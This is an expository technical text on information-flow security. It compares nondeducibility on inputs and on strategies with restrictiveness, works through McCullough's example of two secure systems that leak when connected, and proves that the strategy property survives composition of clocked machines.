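An algorithm can find the largest unwinding relation by sorting states into groups. It first groups states in which the low user sees the same thing. If two states in a group can lead to different groups on the same low input, it splits the group and starts again. If the high input changes which groups a state can lead to, the machine isn't restrictive and the algorithm stops. The original exclusive-or machine fails this last test at once, because D0 leads to L0 if the high user enters 0 and to L1 if they enter 1. Cassez and colleagues give a bound on the running time that is proportional to the cube of the number of states. For 50 states and two possible inputs on each side, the bound is about a million steps times a constant.

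A processor that runs a high program and a low program at the same time illustrates the properties. Each program has its own circuit for easy instructions, such as addition, but they share one for hard instructions, such as multiplication. In a version designed to be fair, the shared circuit gives priority to whichever program it didn't serve last, beginning with the high one. If the low program submits a multiplication at the first tick, the result takes longer when the high program has submitted one too. The low program can detect this delay, so the processor fails even nondeducibility on inputs. In another version, the circuit serves the high program only at even ticks and the low program only at odd ones. That version is restrictive, but when one program doesn't use its turn, the circuit stays idle even if the other has an instruction waiting.

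### Secure machines that fail the quick test

Restrictiveness is the strictest of the three properties, and nondeducibility on inputs is the weakest. To show that restrictiveness demands more than nondeducibility on strategies, Cassez and colleagues give a machine that amounts to this program:

```
read a from high
if a = 1 then b := 0 or 1, chosen unpredictably
show 0 to low
if a = 0 then b := 0 or 1, chosen unpredictably
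show b to low forever
```

The low user sees a 0, followed by either endless 0s or endless 1s. Both are possible whatever the high user does, so no strategy excludes either view. The high input affects only when the machine chooses *b*. After an input of 0, the machine is still undecided, but after an input of 1, it has already settled on 0s or on 1s. An unwinding relation would have to relate the undecided state to one of the settled states. No such relation exists, because the undecided state can still lead to either sequence and each settled state allows only one.

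Cassez and colleagues leave open whether many practical systems are secure by the nondeducibility definitions but have no unwinding relation. Encryption devices that prepare their keys in advance are one plausible group. The repaired exclusive-or machine, which shows the high user the random bit only after the reply, behaves similarly if it draws the bit a tick before it reads the input. Once the bit is fixed at 0, the next low output equals the high input. An unwinding relation can't relate that state to itself or to the state in which the bit is 1, so the machine isn't restrictive, although it satisfies nondeducibility on strategies.

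An analyst can avoid this problem by changing the model so that the machine draws the bit when it reads the input. Every state can then lead to either low output, whatever the high user enters, and relating the states that look alike to the low user gives an unwinding relation. The timing of the draw doesn't affect nondeducibility on strategies, so a proof for the version that draws late also applies to the one that draws early.

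The difference still matters because restrictiveness is *persistent* and neither kind of nondeducibility is. If a machine has a persistent property at the start, it has it from every state it can reach, so new secrets stay safe even if all past ones leak. The machine that draws its key early lacks this protection, because someone who learns its present state can read the next message.

### Two secure systems that leak together

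Different teams build and verify the parts of a large system, so a useful property should survive when the parts are connected. McCullough showed, with an example that McLean describes, that generalized noninterference does not. For clocked machines that accept every input, generalized noninterference is equivalent to nondeducibility on inputs.

The first system, A, accepts high messages and eventually answers each with a high output. A low user may send it the command "cancel". A eventually acknowledges the command on the low screen, and if it has answered every high message by then, it may, but need not, add "nothing to cancel". The second system, B, works the same way, except that it doesn't pass on the acknowledgement.

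Each system is secure by itself. If "nothing to cancel" appears, there may have been any number of high messages, all answered in time. If it doesn't appear, the system may have left it out.

The two systems can be connected so that each system's high outputs are the other's high inputs, and A's acknowledgement serves as B's cancel command. Once a high message enters from outside, A's answer to it becomes a message to B, B's answer becomes a message to A, and so on forever. If messages take no time to cross, one system or the other then always has a message waiting, so they can never both report "nothing to cancel". A low user who sees that report from both therefore knows that there was no high message.

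McLean calculates how much information a Trojan horse could send this way. The calculation assumes that a system with nothing to cancel reports this half the time, and that a circulating message is equally likely to be in either system.

| Low user sees "nothing to cancel" from | No high message | High message |
|---|---|---|
| neither system | 25% | 50% |
| A only | 25% | 25% |
| B only | 25% | 25% |
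| both systems | 25% | 0% |

These probabilities give a capacity of about 0.16 bits per attempt, close to McLean's figure of 0.17. He points out that connecting the systems may create this channel where none existed before. Neither system leaks anything on its own if each answers messages faster than a Trojan horse can submit them.

McLean traces the failure of generalized noninterference in combined systems to feedback. The property survives if two systems run side by side, or if system A passes its outputs to system B and gets nothing back. If B also sends outputs to A, those outputs must match the inputs in A's run, which rules out many of the runs that made each system secure. Separability survives feedback, but it forbids harmless flows of information from low to high.

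### Why strategies survive the connection

Cassez and colleagues report that nondeducibility on strategies is preserved when systems are combined, and credit the result to Millen's *Hookup Security for Synchronous Machines* (1990). McLean cites the same paper but describes the result as covering "asynchronous composition", which seems to conflict with the paper's title. Neither McLean nor Cassez and colleagues list the conditions under which the result holds, although Cassez and colleagues note that it needs a more detailed model, in which each machine has several input and output lines.

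We can prove a version of the result directly for machines with a shared clock. Suppose A and B both satisfy nondeducibility on strategies and accept every input, a signal from one reaches the other one tick later, and no high output feeds a low input. Take any possible low view of the combined system, including the signals on the low wires between A and B, and any strategy π for the high user outside.

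1. Think of A as playing a game against whoever supplies its high inputs. That player chooses the inputs, and A chooses what the player sees in response. The player wins by making A's part of the low view impossible. Since A satisfies nondeducibility on strategies, the player has no winning strategy.
2. The game lasts a fixed number of ticks and both sides see every move, so one side must have a winning strategy. It must be A. In other words, A has a way of choosing its high outputs that keeps its part of the low view possible whatever high inputs arrive. The same goes for B.
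3. Let A and B both choose their high outputs in this way, while π supplies the inputs from outside. Both parts of the low view remain possible to the end, so the combined system has a run that is consistent with π and has the chosen low view.

The proof fails for nondeducibility on inputs, which only guarantees that the low view is compatible with each fixed list of high inputs. What a connected machine sends depends on what it has received, so it acts as a strategy rather than a fixed list, even if nobody intended it to. A property that ignores strategies is therefore too weak for connected systems, even if every user and program on the high side is honest.

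McCullough's example doesn't contradict the proof, because neither of his systems satisfies nondeducibility on strategies. A high user can keep one message waiting at all times by sending A a message, then another as soon as each answer appears. This strategy rules out "nothing to cancel". B does the same thing automatically when connected to A.

This helps considerably in practice, because checking a large system as a whole for nondeducibility on strategies may be infeasible. An analyst can instead check its components separately and then check the wiring. Restrictiveness can be checked the same way and is much easier to test, so it makes sense to test each component for it first and do the longer check for nondeducibility on strategies only on those that fail.

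### More than two levels

Real policies often have several levels. If the levels form a single line, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret, the analyst can check each boundary between neighboring levels, treating everyone above it as the high side and everyone below it as the low side. Four levels therefore need three checks. Each check allows for the possibility that all users on one side are working together.

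Some policies also divide a level into compartments that must not learn about each other, such as two secret projects. The result can then depend on whether the analyst groups the compartments together. Suppose the exclusive-or machine displays its random bit to project 1 but takes its input from project 2. Neither project alone can exclude a low view, because project 1 can't type and project 2 can't see the bit. But if the projects can communicate some other way, they can control the low screen together.

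Grouping them is the safe choice, but it rejects this machine even if the projects are isolated. An exact analysis would have to look for a pair of strategies in which each project uses only what it sees, and problems of this kind can be much harder. Pnueli and Rosner proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether two agents with separate views have strategies that achieve a given goal. For goals about the order of events, *Synthesis of Distributed Systems from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Wilke, 2005) shows that the problem becomes decidable if the agents form a line in which each sees everything that the next one sees. Agents have this kind of access when their security clearances form a single line.

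### Building the attack automatically

*Synthesis* means constructing strategies from a statement of what they should achieve. van der Meyden and Wilke apply it to secrecy by asking whether a high agent and a low agent can work together to pass on a secret fact *p*. Their goal is

F(*K*_Low *p* ∨ *K*_Low ¬*p*),

which means that the low agent eventually knows that *p* is true or knows that it is false. If there are strategies that guarantee this, the system has *strong deducibility on strategies*. The high agent sees everything that the low agent sees, so the two form a line, and van der Meyden and Wilke prove that an algorithm can decide whether such strategies exist.

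This standard for an attack is stricter than Wittbold and Johnson's because the low agent must learn the secret in every run, whereas a system fails nondeducibility on strategies if the low side can deduce something in even one. For example, suppose a machine tosses a coin at each tick, and passes the high user's bit to the low user on heads but shows a blank on tails. The low user will almost certainly get the bit soon. But an endless series of tails is possible, so the attack isn't guaranteed and the machine doesn't have strong deducibility. A system that is safe by this standard may therefore leak badly. However, the low agent can also choose a strategy under this standard, which favors attackers.

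The algorithm constructs attacks, but the approach doesn't extend easily to constructing secure systems. It depends on the goal being *positive*, meaning that agents may be required to know things but never required not to know them. Secrecy requires the low agent *not* to know something. For goals that mix both kinds of requirement, van der Meyden and Wilke prove that synthesis is undecidable, even with two agents, one of whom sees everything and the other nothing. Synthesis is decidable if agents can communicate only by broadcasts that everyone receives at once, but such a system has little use for a hierarchy of clearances.

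### Logics and proof tools

A general-purpose checker needs the property stated in a formal language. Huang and van der Meyden's logic, which treats a strategy as part of the system's state, can express it directly. *Nondeduciblity on strategies in the temporal logic of knowledge* (Dima and Enea, 2007) takes a different approach that builds on Halpern and O'Neill's work. It adds operators for knowledge and the past to CTL*, a standard logic for describing a system's possible futures. The resulting logic has no symbols for strategies, so the paper uses ordinary formulas to describe sets of strategies and gives axioms that a formula must satisfy to count as such a description.

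Automatic checkers of this kind mostly need a finite model. With a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, people can reason about larger systems one component at a time. In *Compositional BD Security*, Bauereiss and Popescu (2025) provide machine-checked theorems for a related property, bounded-deducibility security, which limits what an observer may deduce about a system's secrets. The theorems extend the property from individual components to a system in which those components exchange messages. The method has had at least one substantial application, verifying CoSMeDis, a distributed social media platform.
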